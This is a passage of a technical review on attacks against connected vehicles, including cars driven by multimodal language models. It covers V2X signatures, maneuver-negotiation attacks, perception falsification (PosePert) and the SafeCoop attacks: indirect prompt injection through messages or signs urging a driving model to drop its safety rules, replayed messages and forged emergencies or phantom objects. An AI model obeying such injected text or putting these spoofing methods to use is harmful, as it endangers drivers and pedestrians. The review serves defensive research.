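# Adversarial Prompts and Forged Intent Messages Against Vehicles Driven by Multimodal Language Models

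## How vehicles exchange messages and how language models read them

Vehicle-to-everything communication (V2X) is the exchange of radio messages between vehicles, roadside units and other road users. It can give a car information that its own sensors cannot, such as a warning that a truck has braked hard beyond a bend. Engineers designed these messages as numbers and fixed codes for conventional software to process. In recent years, researchers have built experimental vehicles that use a multimodal language model, which takes in images and text and responds in text. The model interprets images of the road and exchanges ordinary sentences with the models in other vehicles. Anyone who can show the model text on a sign or send it text in a radio message has some influence over how the car drives.

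Two radio technologies carry V2X traffic, according to the survey *Security in Collaborative Driving* (2026). Dedicated short-range communications are based on the Wi-Fi standard IEEE 802.11p, while cellular V2X is based on mobile phone standards and connects vehicles either directly or through the network. The messages follow published formats. In Europe, Cooperative Awareness Messages report the sender's position, speed and heading up to ten times a second, and Decentralized Environmental Notification Messages warn of events such as a stopped vehicle. SAE International, an engineering standards body, has also defined a numeric message for sharing planned maneuvers. An intent message is any message that describes what its sender plans to do next, whether in numbers or text.

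The simplest example is at a junction. Car A is waiting to turn left across the path of car B, which is approaching from the opposite direction and plans to go straight. A sends B a message that it will yield.

### From sensor data to sentences

Research on cooperative driving began with vehicles sharing perception data, and it settled on three kinds. Car A can send car B raw sensor data, such as camera images or laser scanner point clouds, which keeps all the detail but needs a lot of radio capacity. It can send neural features, the arrays of numbers its perception network computes while recognizing objects. These are smaller, but car B can use them only if its own network represents the world in a compatible way. Car A can also send a list of detected objects and their positions, which is compact but loses most of the context.

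None of the three kinds of perception data would show B that A intends to yield. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025) argued for plain language in *LangCoop* partly because sentences can carry intentions and reasons as well as observations. They cited a driverless Waymo car that stopped inside a construction zone and confused everyone around it, and suggested that such a car could have sent out its reason, unclear signage. They also expected language to work across manufacturers, since a car can read a sentence without knowing which network produced it. V2X can already carry intentions without language, though, because SAE's maneuver message encodes them as numbers.

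LangCoop is a system for two or more cars, each with a multimodal language model that describes the scene, the relevant objects, the car's next goal and its intended action. Each car combines these descriptions with its location, speed and acceleration in one message. The researchers tested LangCoop in ten two-car scenarios in the driving simulator CARLA and measured the driving score, which is the share of the route completed multiplied by penalties for collisions and other infractions. The two cars scored 13.5 and 11.4 out of 100 without communication, 35.1 and 42.8 when they shared only text messages, and 15.3 and 31.3 when they shared only camera images.

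The paper's claim of a 96% saving comes from comparing text messages, which averaged 1.8 kilobytes, with compressed images, which averaged 43.1 kilobytes. This comparison favors text somewhat, because the standard numeric status messages that cars already send take only a few hundred bytes.

The claim about different makers has mixed support. When Gao and colleagues paired a car running GPT-4o-mini with one running Gemini and let them exchange images and text, both scores more than tripled (18.2 to 59.1 and 12.6 to 45.3). In a pair with Llama 3.2, the GPT-4o-mini car improved about as much, but the Llama car went only from 11.5 to 12.6, evidently because its model could make little use of messages even in a common language.

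Cui, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested in *CoopReflect*, first circulated as *Talking Vehicles*, whether language models can cooperate this way without practice. Their simulated cars read written descriptions of the scene instead of camera images, and every half second of simulated time each car chose a driving command and wrote a message. Untrained models mostly failed, either because the messages left out what the other car needed or because the receiving model chose the wrong command even when the message made sense to a human reader. In a highway-exit scenario with no attacker, the untrained cars succeeded 66% of the time without messages and 47% with them.

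The remedy was a debriefing after failed runs, in which the models discussed what had gone wrong and agreed on a strategy. This strategy then became part of each model's instructions. Success rates rose to between 81% and 96% across six scenarios. In some scenarios, the models switched from elaborate sentences to short signals such as "hold" and "go" because they had trouble interpreting each other's longer messages. The study assumes that the cooperating vehicles all try to help one another, which matters a good deal for security.

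Cars that negotiate go further and agree on a joint plan before any of them moves. *CoLMIN* (Huang, Fan et al., 2026) starts from almost the same junction as the one above, with A turning left, B going straight and each expecting the other to give way. It finds that when each car proposes a single plan, both tend to stick to their own and the negotiation stalls. In CoLMIN, the language model instead proposes several joint plans, one of which may have A yield to B. An evaluator scores each plan on safety (weighted 0.5), efficiency (0.2) and the cars' willingness to carry it out, called consensus (0.3). The negotiation ends when a plan scores 0.85. If none does within three rounds, the cars use the highest-scoring plan. In CARLA, CoLMIN reached a driving score of 90.1, against 88.5 for its predecessor CoLMDriver. With pedestrians and cyclists present, the scores were 78.9 and 77.1.

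CoLMIN computes the safety score from the paths the cars would follow if they carried out the plan. A plan in which A yields therefore scores as safe, but the cars are safe only if A actually does so.

Plain-language messages have drawbacks even when every sender is honest. They are slow to produce because a language model writes one word fragment at a time, and putting the model's internal representation of the scene into words discards information. *LACO* (Chen, Wu and Lee, 2026) gives both as reasons to exchange the models' internal states instead. The delay was severe in CoopReflect, where the large model took about ten seconds of real time for each decision. A small model trained to imitate it took between 0.14 and 0.45 seconds.

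### The loop from camera to brake

The systems differ in detail but share a basic cycle, which Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *SafeCoop*, wrote down before simulating attacks on it. For vehicle $i$ at time $t$:

$$r_i = R_i(o_i^{t-k:t}), \qquad l_i = (r_i, s_i), \qquad a_i = D_i\big(o_i^{t-k:t},\; l_i,\; \{T_{ji}(l_j) : j \neq i\}\big)$$

Vehicle $i$ records sensor observations $o_i^{t-k:t}$ over the last $k$ steps. Its reasoning module $R_i$ turns them into text $r_i$, which contains a scene description, the objects, the goal and the intention. The vehicle combines this text with its position, speed and heading, $s_i$, and sends the resulting message $l_i$ to the other vehicles. Its action module $D_i$ then picks an action $a_i$ using the vehicle's own observations, its own message and the messages from every other vehicle $j$, which a function $T_{ji}$ first converts to vehicle $i$'s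 point of view.

At the junction, A's text would be something like "waiting to turn left, one oncoming car, I will yield", together with its coordinates and a speed of zero. B's action module receives this message and B's own camera view, in which A is stationary, and B keeps its speed. A stationary car looks the same whether it is about to wait or pull out, so B relies on the message to tell which A will do. Gao and colleagues had shown the same effect in LangCoop, where a following car that had meant to continue slowed down after receiving the intent "slow down" from the car ahead.

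Inside the model, these inputs are less separate than the equation suggests. CoopReflect gives the model the general knowledge, the agreed strategy, the car's observations and the received messages as one continuous text, and the model generates the driving command as a continuation of it. Labels can mark which part came from outside, but they are also only text, and nothing in the model's construction ensures that it treats a sentence from another car as information and a sentence from its operator as an instruction. Small changes in wording also have large effects. In LangCoop, adding an explicit instruction to avoid collisions improved the driving substantially.

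### What a signature proves

V2X security relies largely on digital signatures. Before sending, A's radio unit computes a short digest of the message and signs it with a secret key. It attaches a certificate in which a trusted authority vouches for the matching public key. B recomputes the digest, uses the public key to check the signature, and confirms that the certificate is genuine and still valid. In the EU, the system behind these certificates is managed by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. The Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) gives the cost as 6.26 million euros for 2017 to 2026.

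If the check succeeds, B can confirm that the message came from a device holding a certified key and that nobody has altered it since. To protect drivers' privacy, vehicles switch between short-lived certificates that do not name the owner, so B can tell that the sender is an admitted participant but not whose car it is.

B cannot tell from the signature whether the message is true. A's software may be faulty, A's owner may have tampered with it, or an attacker may have gained access to the car and changed the text before the radio unit signed it. In each case, "I will yield" arrives with a valid signature. Checking whether a correctly signed message is true or plausible is a separate field called misbehavior detection. The industry also treats the two separately. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) from 5GAA, an association of car and telecommunications companies, lists a report on managing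 credentials and a different paper on assessing how far to trust what other systems send.

### Four things a sentence leaves open

An honest, signed message can still mislead if the receiver reads it differently from how the sender meant it. A message is semantically ambiguous when its place, time, force or authority can be read in more than one way. For example, vehicle A might tell vehicle B, "I will yield to the nearby car on the left. Go ahead."

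B must work out whose left A is referring to. The two cars face each other, so A's left is B's right, and a model that reads the phrase from B's viewpoint will look for the wrong car. Converting between viewpoints is routine with coordinates but not with words, so Gao and colleagues added a component to SafeCoop to do it. One language model extracts the object, distance, angle and a confidence value from the sentence, ordinary geometry converts these to the receiver's position, and a second model rewrites the sentence from the receiver's viewpoint.

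That conversion needs a distance, and "nearby" does not give one. It could mean B, 15 meters away, or another car at 60 meters, in which case A has not committed to yielding to B. The message also does not specify how long A will yield, which could be until B has passed or only for the next few seconds.

"Go ahead" can be a report that A leaves the road free or an order to B to drive. Some experimental systems use orders. In *Exploring LLM in Semantic Communication for V2X Networks* (2026), five simulated cars send reports to a central server, where a language model replies with commands, such as a lane change, that the cars are supposed to obey. A vehicle that might receive both reports and orders cannot treat all incoming text as just information.

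If the message is an order, B has to decide whether the sender has the authority to give it. A can report its own plans, but it has no authority to send B through a red light or past a pedestrian. A police officer might have that authority. The LangCoop paper envisions traffic managers asking a car in plain language to move to the side, but the wording of such a request doesn't show who wrote it.

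Numeric message formats fix most of a message's meaning in advance. Coordinates give the place, timestamps give the time, the message type distinguishes a status report from a request, and the certificate lists the kinds of message its holder may sign. If a signed message includes a free-text field, the signature covers the text, but the other constraints don't apply to what the text says.

### Commanding the reader and lying about the sender

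An adversarial prompt is text written to make a model act against its operator's interest. The attack is an indirect prompt injection when the text comes from material the model reads, such as a sign or a message, rather than from its user. At the junction, A's message might contain a command for B's model to disregard its safety rules. The command need not state anything about A. It works only if B's model treats that part of the message as an instruction.

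A falsified intent message misstates the sender's plan or comes from a sender that does not exist. For example, A writes "I will yield" and then turns across B's path. B's model may correctly treat the sentence as a report from A and reasonably conclude that the road is free, but the conclusion is wrong because the report is false. The same false report can also mislead conventional software that reads only numbers, whereas an adversarial prompt works only if the receiver uses a language model.

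The distinction matters most for defense. A filter that looks for commands addressed to the model may catch an adversarial prompt, but it will not flag a false "I will yield", because an honest driver would send the same words. Comparing the message with what A's car then does can expose the lie, though perhaps too late. This comparison is of little use against a command, which makes no claim to check. "Go ahead" is hard to classify as either a lie or a command, and an attacker can put both into the same message.

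### What is on the road

The V2X messages in use today mostly warn drivers. 5GAA describes its members' current work as warnings about roadworks, hazards and emergency vehicles. It places exchanging intentions and negotiating maneuvers in a later stage, with highly automated driving. Its roadmap of uses to 2030 includes cooperative maneuvers but does not list free text between vehicles. All the language-based systems described above ran in simulation. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found that work across roughly 400 publications was also concentrated on simulators, fixed benchmarks and offline tests.

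Europe has about 2.5 million vehicles equipped to exchange messages and around 3,000 roadside units, according to a Toyota engineer quoted by Traffic Technology Today. Volkswagen has built about 2.3 million of the cars sold there with the technology, according to eeNews Europe's *Car2X vehicle to everything technology aims to reduce crashes in Europe*. These Volkswagens show the alerts on the dashboard. The European Commission reports that several EU countries run services on common specifications, and that the C-Roads platform of road authorities and operators published a first harmonized radio profile in September 2025.

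Deployment elsewhere is uneven. 5GAA reports China's first national standard for direct cellular V2X in 2025, a 50-kilometer test corridor in South Korea, and a first deployment district in Atlanta, but the US national deployment plan was paused after the change of administration.

Some production cars use language models for voice assistance and, more recently, for driving. Volkswagen began offering ChatGPT through its voice assistant in 2024, where it answers people in the cabin but does not steer. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and text and outputs a driving path or control action, sometimes with written reasoning, as Nvidia's Alpamayo does. The Chinese carmaker Li Auto began putting a model of this type into its customers' cars in 2025. A model that drives from camera images can receive written text from any sign the camera can see, even without a V2X radio.

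## False maneuver intents in signed numeric messages

A car can send a false plan as easily in numbers as in a sentence. SAE International's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023), known as J3186, defines a complete negotiation procedure, the Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service, which includes a numeric maneuver message. The receiving car's planning software reads the numbers and picks a path without using a language model.

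### How cars agree on a maneuver

A receiver that gets only a car's position and speed has to predict what the car will do next. J3186 lets cars share their planned maneuvers and request changes to other cars' plans. In *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service*, Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues (2022) describe this procedure and then look for ways to abuse it.

Suppose a car is about to overtake a slower one in its lane. It sends a request that lists the vehicles involved and splits the maneuver into two parts. In the first, the slower car moves over, and in the second, the faster car passes. For each part, the request specifies the vehicle that will carry it out, the stretch of road needed, and the start and end times. The request also includes a session number, because a car may be negotiating several maneuvers at once.

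Every participant then answers that it agrees or disagrees. A single refusal ends the negotiation, and the maneuver starts only if everyone agrees. Any participant can cancel during the maneuver, for example because of a flat tire. The maneuver is complete once every participant confirms that it has finished its part.

The requester can address one vehicle, every vehicle in range, or a group it selects by adjusting the strength and direction of its radio signal. Ambulances, police cars and other special vehicles use a separate protocol without negotiation, so other vehicles have no opportunity to refuse.

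Senders sign every message, but they can sign false ones, and nothing in the exchange forces a car to do what it has agreed to do.

### Sixteen attacks on the procedure

Monteuuis and colleagues, all at the chipmaker Qualcomm, published their assessment in November 2022. SAE issued the first edition of J3186 four months later, so the researchers evidently worked from a draft. They knew of no earlier research on the security of this kind of service.

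They classify attackers in five ways. An internal attacker holds valid credentials, while an external one cannot sign messages properly. A malicious attacker wants to do harm, while a rational one seeks personal benefit and is therefore easier to predict. An attacker can be active or only listen, and can control equipment in one place or across the network. An attacker can also reach the target directly or indirectly, for instance by fooling a car's sensors so that the car sends out a bad maneuver. The assessment assumes an attacker who can put any value into any field of the message.

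The researchers rated each attack high, medium or low on three criteria. Reproducibility is how easily someone can repeat the attack. Impact runs from minor harm through traffic jams to accidents. Stealthiness is how hard the attack is to detect. The overall risk is the rating that most of the criteria share, or medium if all three differ. On this scale, Monteuuis and colleagues found eight high-risk attacks, one medium and seven low:

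| What the attacker does | Risk | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and accepts invented maneuvers under several pseudonyms | High | Look for the vehicles with the camera |
| Fills a request with invented vehicles and maneuvers | High | Look for the vehicles with the camera |
| Proposes maneuvers that overlap | High | Test for overlap in time and space |
| Refuses every request | High | Count refusals |
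| Leaves some requests unanswered | High | Exclude and report the sender |
| Sets a maximum speed far above the limit | High | Compare with the limit and nearby traffic |
| Sets a minimum speed far below the limit | High | Compare with the limit and nearby traffic |
| Makes a maneuver last too long, which blocks others | High | Cap the duration, for example at one minute |
| Requests a maneuver in a lane that does not exist | Medium | Count lanes on the map or by camera |
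| States a plausible but wrong vehicle size | Low | Compare with the sender's other messages |
| States a width greater than the lane | Low | Apply a size limit; compare other messages |
| States an implausible length | Low | Apply a size limit; compare other messages |
| Sets the start time after the end time | Low | Compare the two times |
| Sets the start time before the message's own timestamp | Low | Compare with the timestamp |
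| Omits a mandatory field | Low | None given |
| Gives a location in the wrong format for its type | Low | Compare the type with the location |

These ratings are expert judgments, and the researchers did not run the attacks. The list also has a few inconsistencies. Sending a plausible but wrong vehicle size scores high, low and medium on the three criteria, which should make it a medium risk under the researchers' own rule. Overlapping maneuvers score high on impact, but the explanation beside the score is about messages that receivers cannot decode and seems to belong to a different attack.

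A more serious problem is that an attack can count as easy to detect even if it is detected too late. Many attacks score low on stealthiness because the attacker has to sign each message, so someone will eventually report the certificate and an authority will revoke it. Revoking the certificate later does not protect a car that is already changing lanes. Leaving requests unanswered scores high on all three criteria, and it is even harder to detect because a car that ignores a request looks much like one that never received it.

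Some checks also reject genuine requests. For example, an ambulance may have good reason to ask for a speed above the limit, but a detector that rejects every such request would reject the ambulance's too.

The simplest lie, in which a car agrees to yield and then drives on, is not among the 16. The paper comes closest to addressing it in the discussion, which suggests comparing a car's maneuver messages with its basic safety messages, the North American counterpart of Europe's Cooperative Awareness Messages. If the car has agreed to slow down but its position reports show it holding its speed, the messages conflict. This comparison works only if the car reports its position truthfully.

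### Two agreements for the same place

The attack in the paper's worked example works even if every car that makes a promise keeps it. Suppose there is a gap in the lane between two victims, A and B. The attacker, C, contacts A alone and proposes that A finish moving into the gap at a certain time. A agrees. C then contacts B alone and proposes that B finish moving into the same gap at the same time. B also agrees, and both cars head for the gap.

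C deceives A and B by hiding each car's agreement from the other. Every signature in this exchange is valid, because C holds a genuine certificate and signs its own requests, A and B sign their own honest answers, and nobody changes a message on the way. Neither request has to contain a false measurement, because either car could carry out its part safely if the other stayed where it was.

This is why van der Heijden, Dietzel and colleagues (2016), in *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems*, treated misbehavior detection as a second layer of security, against insiders such as C. The table's test for overlap in time and space works well if C puts both maneuvers into one request. Here each request contains only one maneuver, so neither A nor B has another to compare it with. A would need to know something about B's plan, which it could learn if C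 had to broadcast its requests to everyone in range or if B regularly broadcast its intended path. Otherwise, A's camera or radar could show B moving toward the gap, but only after B has started to move, perhaps leaving little time to brake.

Monteuuis and colleagues make a similar point about their defenses, most of which depend on extra information from honest vehicles nearby or from the car's own sensors. The standards therefore have to leave room for messages that repeat what a car could in principle learn elsewhere. Engineers trying to save radio capacity would be tempted to cut those messages.

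### What the standards have added since 2022

When the Qualcomm team wrote, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) had a draft specification for reporting misbehavior that covered awareness and hazard messages but not maneuvers. ETSI published the specification in January 2023, and the current version is *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026).

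It defines misbehavior as sending false or misleading information, or information that local policy does not authorize, whether on purpose or by accident. A car with a broken speed sensor therefore misbehaves in the same sense as an attacker. ETSI sorts the checks into five classes according to what the receiver compares the message with:

1. Plausible limits, such as the highest speed for that type of vehicle.
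2. Earlier messages of the same type from the same sender. A car that reports 100 km/h should not stay in one spot.
3. The receiver's knowledge of its surroundings, such as a map that shows a building where the sender claims to be driving.
4. The receiver's own sensors.
5. Messages of another type, or from other senders.

ETSI gives one example of comparing senders in which two position messages put two vehicles in the same place. Applying the same test to planned positions would expose C's double agreement. But the specification still has no report format for maneuver messages, though it has formats for Cooperative Awareness Messages, hazard notifications and basic safety messages. It does include a general format for cases that fit no known application, and ETSI designed the reports so that it could add new checks later.

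A misbehavior report would also come too late to help A and B. ETSI states that reporting is not a real-time process. A car stores its report until it has a connection, which may be at a roadside unit, a charging station or the owner's home Wi-Fi. An authority then investigates and may revoke the reported sender's certificate. The specification does not cover what the receiving car should do in the meantime. Reports must include the original signed messages, which would be evidence against C because its two requests contradict each other and it could not easily deny sending them.

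An informative annex describes one way for a car to react sooner, by keeping a trust score for each sender. The score runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. For warnings about road events, the receiver first computes how credible the event is from the sender's overall trust and the quality of the information. If the result reaches a threshold, the message-quality score $Q$ rises, and otherwise it falls:

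$$Q \leftarrow \begin{cases} Q + \delta & \text{if the event is credible enough} \\ Q - \mu & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \delta \ll \mu$$

Because $\delta$ is much smaller than $\mu$, a sender gains trust slowly and loses it quickly. ETSI suggests setting both values after extensive road trials and does not specify the threshold. The score depends on past contact, but two cars that meet once at a junction have had little. A car that switches to a new short-lived certificate may start again with a score of 0.5.

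SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) specifies a general report format and outlines the system that would process the reports. ETSI's 2026 version incorporates the SAE format for basic safety messages. The British standards body BSI lists the March 2023 edition of SAE's maneuver standard as current in its catalog.

Europe is still working on its own maneuver service. ETSI's preparatory study, *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (April 2024), distinguishes several classes of service, including status-sharing, intent-sharing and agreement-seeking. Intent-sharing means announcing a plan without asking anyone for consent.

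ETSI has since added a second place for a vehicle to state its intent. The Cooperative Awareness Message can now include a planned path about once a second. ETSI's misbehavior specification lists example checks for position, heading, speed, size and several other measurements in these messages, but the standards still have no published check for the planned path.

### What a car loses by ignoring stated intents

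A car could protect itself from false intents by ignoring all intent messages and predicting its neighbors' maneuvers from their movement. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), in *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, measured roughly what would be lost by doing so. They simulated a five-kilometer highway with three lanes in each direction, where a car planning to change lanes could request that a neighbor make room by braking gently for one second. The coordination followed the SAE standard.

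Before asking, the car had to predict whether the lane change would help it and whether the neighbor's braking would be enough. In one set of runs it assumed the vehicles around it would keep their current speed, while in the other it knew their plans. Knowing these plans raised the share of coordinated lane changes that succeeded from 57% to 85% in lighter traffic and from 41% to 79% in denser traffic. The results were nearly the same with a stationary vehicle blocking the right lane (55% to 85%, and 47% to 79%).

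The gain probably overstates the benefit of intent-sharing somewhat. The simulator calculated the neighbors' plans with the same rules it used to move them, so the plans were almost always right, and no vehicle sent a false one. The alternative was also simple, since it assumed that neighbors kept a constant speed. Assuming constant acceleration instead gave similar results, but a better predictor might close part of the gap.

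Even so, most failures in this study were lane changes that a car abandoned or did not finish in time because traffic developed differently than expected. Believing a false intent can cause a crash, which is worse than the less smooth traffic that results from ignoring stated intents. A cautious design would use the intent to decide which maneuvers are worth trying, and keep enough distance to stop if the intent turns out to be false.

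Molina-Masegosa and colleagues also describe a feedback loop that improves the predictions. Each car uses its neighbors' plans to make its own, then broadcasts the result. The same loop could spread the effects of a false intent. An uncompromised car that accepts the false intent would adjust its plan and accurately broadcast the new one to the cars behind it.

### How a false message spreads through honest cars

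Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026) recorded this kind of spread in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, using false reports of current movement instead of false plans. They extended VaN3Twin, a simulator for traffic and radio networks, so that a car can change speed in response to a message and report the new speed in its next message. Older datasets for misbehavior detection mostly contain recorded messages, which cannot show how the traffic would have reacted.

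The framework has 76 attack profiles in nine groups. Some falsify a car's position, speed, acceleration, heading or size. Others replay old messages, flood the radio channel, invent vehicles, or target safety functions such as emergency-brake warnings. All the attacks use awareness and hazard messages, and none falsifies a J3186 maneuver negotiation. However, receiving cars use the data in these messages to predict future movement, so the effect can resemble that of a false intent.

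The test scenario had 1,870 vehicles, of which 374 were attackers. Another 150 vehicles adjusted their speed in response to messages, using functions for following the car ahead, reacting to emergency braking, and warning of collisions at intersections. Each run simulated an hour of traffic.

In one encounter, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 m/s (about 166 km/h). The car behind it interpreted this as the road ahead clearing and set a target speed of 18 m/s (about 65 km/h). Two seconds later, it hit the stationary car at about 24 km/h. Several of the ETSI checks could have prevented this. The reported speed was implausible for most roads, and the camera or radar would have shown that the car was stationary. If the attacker kept reporting the car's true position, the speed was also inconsistent with that position. The simulated cars ran none of these checks, which Gaber and colleagues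 leave to later work.

The indirect case is harder to defend against. A stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, and an honest car behind it started to move. That car's next message correctly reported its own movement. A second honest car received that message and also began to accelerate from rest, just under a second after the attacker's report. Because the first honest car's message was accurate and would have agreed with the second car's sensors, no check on truth or plausibility could have flagged it, and the attack had to be stopped at the first honest car or earlier.

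This single recorded sequence shows that such a spread can happen, but not how often. The collision counts are more mixed. Without any attack, the scenario produced 66 collisions. False speed reports raised this to 105, and in 17 of those at least one car was acting on an attacked message at the time. The other eight runs had between 60 and 76 collisions, and four of them had fewer than the run without attacks. All nine groups of attacks together again produced 66 collisions, although near misses, in which two vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding, rose from 794 to 859.

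Each case ran only once, with one random seed, so differences of a few collisions may be due to chance. The researchers turned off the simulator's safe-distance rule whenever a car was following a command from a message, which makes crashes more likely than in a car with working emergency braking. They also turned off message signing, but this matters less because the attackers could have signed every false report.

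### Falsifying the evidence

Many of the checks in this section ultimately depend on the receiving car's own view of the road. They stop working if an attacker can also change that view. Monteuuis and colleagues warned that a car cannot use its own traffic prediction to check a maneuver message once that prediction has been corrupted.

In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) demonstrated such an attack, called PosePert, on cars that share neural features. It falsifies perception data rather than intent. Over successive frames, the attacker's car alters the features it shares so that a real vehicle near the victim appears up to half a meter from its true position. The victim's tracking software interprets the shifted positions as sideways movement, and its prediction software extends that movement into a lane change that no vehicle has announced.

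A shift of half a meter is small enough to pass most existing defenses. One compares the area marked as occupied in the shared data with what each car's own sensors detect, and raises an alarm if the mismatch is large. A car shifted by half a meter still covers most of its original position, so the mismatch is small. Other defenses measure how much the shared features differ overall, but the attack changes less than 0.04% of them.

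The researchers tested PosePert in closed loop in the CARLA simulator, where the victim's braking changed what it saw next. In 12 runs on clear roads, the attack shifted the apparent position of a car in the neighboring lane toward the victim. The victim braked needlessly in nine and slowed by 11.7 km/h on average, about half its speed, within a second. In ten other runs, a stopped car stuck out slightly into the victim's lane, and the attack made it appear out of the way. The victim braked late in four of these, and in the worst case it was a tenth of a second from a collision and could no longer stop safely.

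Their defense, PoseGuard, checks only objects that could affect the car's driving. It compares each object's position in the combined data with its position according to the car's own sensors. If the two disagree, it compares the features that each vehicle shared for that small area, where a manipulation stands out much more than it does across the whole scene. PoseGuard detected the attack in all 22 simulated runs.

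With the alarm threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, Zhang and colleagues detected 58% to 84% of the multi-frame attacks in a simulated dataset and about half in a dataset recorded with real vehicles. On the recorded data, the best older defense they tested caught at most about 13%.

The perfect score also depends on the attacker's use of amplification. PosePert amplifies its false features, by a factor of two in the closed-loop runs, to outweigh the data from honest vehicles, and PoseGuard mostly detects this amplification. In tests on single frames from the simulated dataset, attacks without amplification still moved the object close to the intended position in 42% to 68% of cases, and PoseGuard caught only 9% to 15%. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe PoseGuard as a way to reduce the attacker's chances, not as a cure.

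The attack assumes a car with separate software for perception, tracking, prediction and planning, and an attacker who knows the perception network. The researchers did not test cars in which a single model does all four tasks. PoseGuard only raises an alarm, and the researchers leave the question of how the car should then recover to future work.

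## False text messages among language-model vehicles: the SafeCoop attacks

An attacker can falsify much more in a plain-language message than in a numeric maneuver message, which is limited to the fields its standard provides. In SafeCoop, published in October 2025, Gao and colleagues measured what such an attacker can do to cars that describe the road in text, send the text and act on the text they receive. They call it the first systematic study of safety in this kind of driving.

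The tests ran in the CARLA simulator on 32 predefined critical scenarios. In each, four connected cars drive among other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and can exchange messages when up to 200 meters apart. All four use the LangCoop driving software with GPT-4.1-mini, which also writes the attacker's false text.

In LangCoop, the model's output controls the car fairly directly, so a false sentence that changes the output also changes how the car moves. The model normally gives a speed and a turning curvature over time. Gao and colleagues also tried asking it for exact points along the path, but the two cars then scored only 5.0 and 1.3 out of 100, compared with 33.1 and 48.8 when it gave speed and curvature.

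Two features of the setup limit how far the results generalize. The simulator pauses until every model has answered, so slow answers don't affect the driving. The driving results also come from a single small model, and another model might resist the attacks better or follow false text more readily. In LangCoop, changing the model from Llama 3.2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised the second car's score from 19.0 to 72.1.

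### The attack as a formula

Gao and colleagues define an attack as a function $\Phi$ that changes the message from vehicle $i$ so that vehicle $j$ drives as badly as possible:

$$\min_{\Phi}\; M(a_j), \qquad a_j = D_j\big(o_j,\; l_j,\; T_{ij}(\hat{l}_i),\; \{T_{kj}(l_k) : k \neq i, j\}\big), \qquad \hat{l}_i = \Phi(l_i)$$

$M$ is a measure of driving performance, such as how often the car avoids collisions. The other symbols have the same meaning as in the equation for the basic driving cycle, except that the altered message $\hat{l}_i$ replaces the original. The attacker controls only this message. The camera images and everything the other cars send are genuine.

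The experiments don't solve this minimization. Most of the attacks follow fixed recipes, such as dropping random parts of a message or inserting a random line from a prepared list. A language model fits some of the false text to the scene, but the attacks include no search for the most damaging version. An attacker who tuned the messages to one junction and one model could probably do more harm than the published attacks did.

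### How "nearby" becomes a distance

To convert a message to the receiver's viewpoint, SafeCoop first uses a language model, called the parser, to turn the text into numbers. "A red vehicle nearby in front" becomes a red vehicle at a distance of 4 meters and an angle of 0 degrees, with a confidence of 0.3. The 4 meters is a guess, and the parser's sample instructions suggest 5 meters for "nearby." An exact description, such as a pedestrian 4.2 meters to the right and 3.31 meters ahead, becomes a distance of 5.35 meters and an angle of about 52 degrees to the right, with a confidence of 1.

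The geometry treats the road as flat, so it only has to rotate and shift the position. Suppose the sender faces the receiver from 20 meters away. If $x$ is the distance ahead of a car and $y$ the distance to its left, the conversion from sender $s$ to receiver $r$ is

$$x_r = 20 - x_s, \qquad y_r = -y_s$$

An object 4 meters ahead of the sender is therefore 16 meters ahead of the receiver. The pedestrian on the sender's right is on the receiver's left.

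The parser's guess about distance can be dangerous even when the sender tells the truth and no attacker is involved. If the sender used "nearby" for an object 12 meters away, the object is only 8 meters from the receiver, but the parser places it at 16. A car traveling at 30 km/h needs about 13 meters to stop, assuming one second to react and hard braking at 8 m/s², so it can stop for an object at 16 meters but not for one at 8.

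The second language model, which turns the numbers back into words, is instructed to use vague expressions for positions with low confidence, so the object at 16 meters may be described as "nearby" or "far away". The driving model then has to interpret the distance again without the confidence value. In one of the paper's examples, the output describes a red vehicle as nearby but gives its angle as exactly 10 degrees.

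The geometry also depends on the sender's position and heading, which presumably come from the vehicle data in the message. If the reported heading is wrong by 10 degrees, an object 20 meters ahead of the sender is placed about 3.5 meters too far to one side, roughly the width of a lane. A single false value can displace every object in the message, even if the sender described them all correctly. The paper gives no error rate for the translation, so it isn't clear how much of the bad driving in the tests came from the system misplacing accurately described objects.

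### Blocked and outdated messages

The simplest attack is to jam the radio signal or flood the channel with data, which requires no access to the text. Gao and colleagues simulate this by dropping random parts of messages or cutting off all communication between certain pairs of cars.

An attacker who can record messages can also replay them. The receiver gets an old message either instead of the current one or alongside it. If it gets both, it has to reconcile them. The old message was accurate when sent, but a car moving at 50 km/h covers almost 70 meters in five seconds, so a five-second-old message places the car that far behind its real position.

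The replayed message carries a genuine digital signature, so checking the signature alone would not expose the replay. A signed timestamp would expose it if the receiver checks the time. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend timestamps, sequence numbers and comparisons between cars. In their tests, legitimate messages are unusually fresh because the simulator waits for the models. On a real road, a large model might take seconds to write a legitimate message, which would make a deliberate delay harder to recognize.

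### Falsified messages

Content spoofing means changing what a message says while leaving it plausible. SafeCoop alters four parts of the message.

To forge the scene description, a language model reads the real one and invents the emergency that best fits it, such as a swerving motorcycle. It also adds the evasive action that the emergency would require, so the receiver gets a coherent account of a danger that doesn't exist.

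One version of the attack shifts every object in the object description by the same distance, about 58 meters, and leaves the rest of the wording unchanged. Other versions omit objects, change their features or place invented ones in the receiver's blind spot. The 58-meter shift is more than a hundred times the half-meter shift in PosePert. A receiver could detect the shift with its own camera if either the real or the false location is in view. Invented objects in the blind spot are harder to check because the camera does not cover that area.

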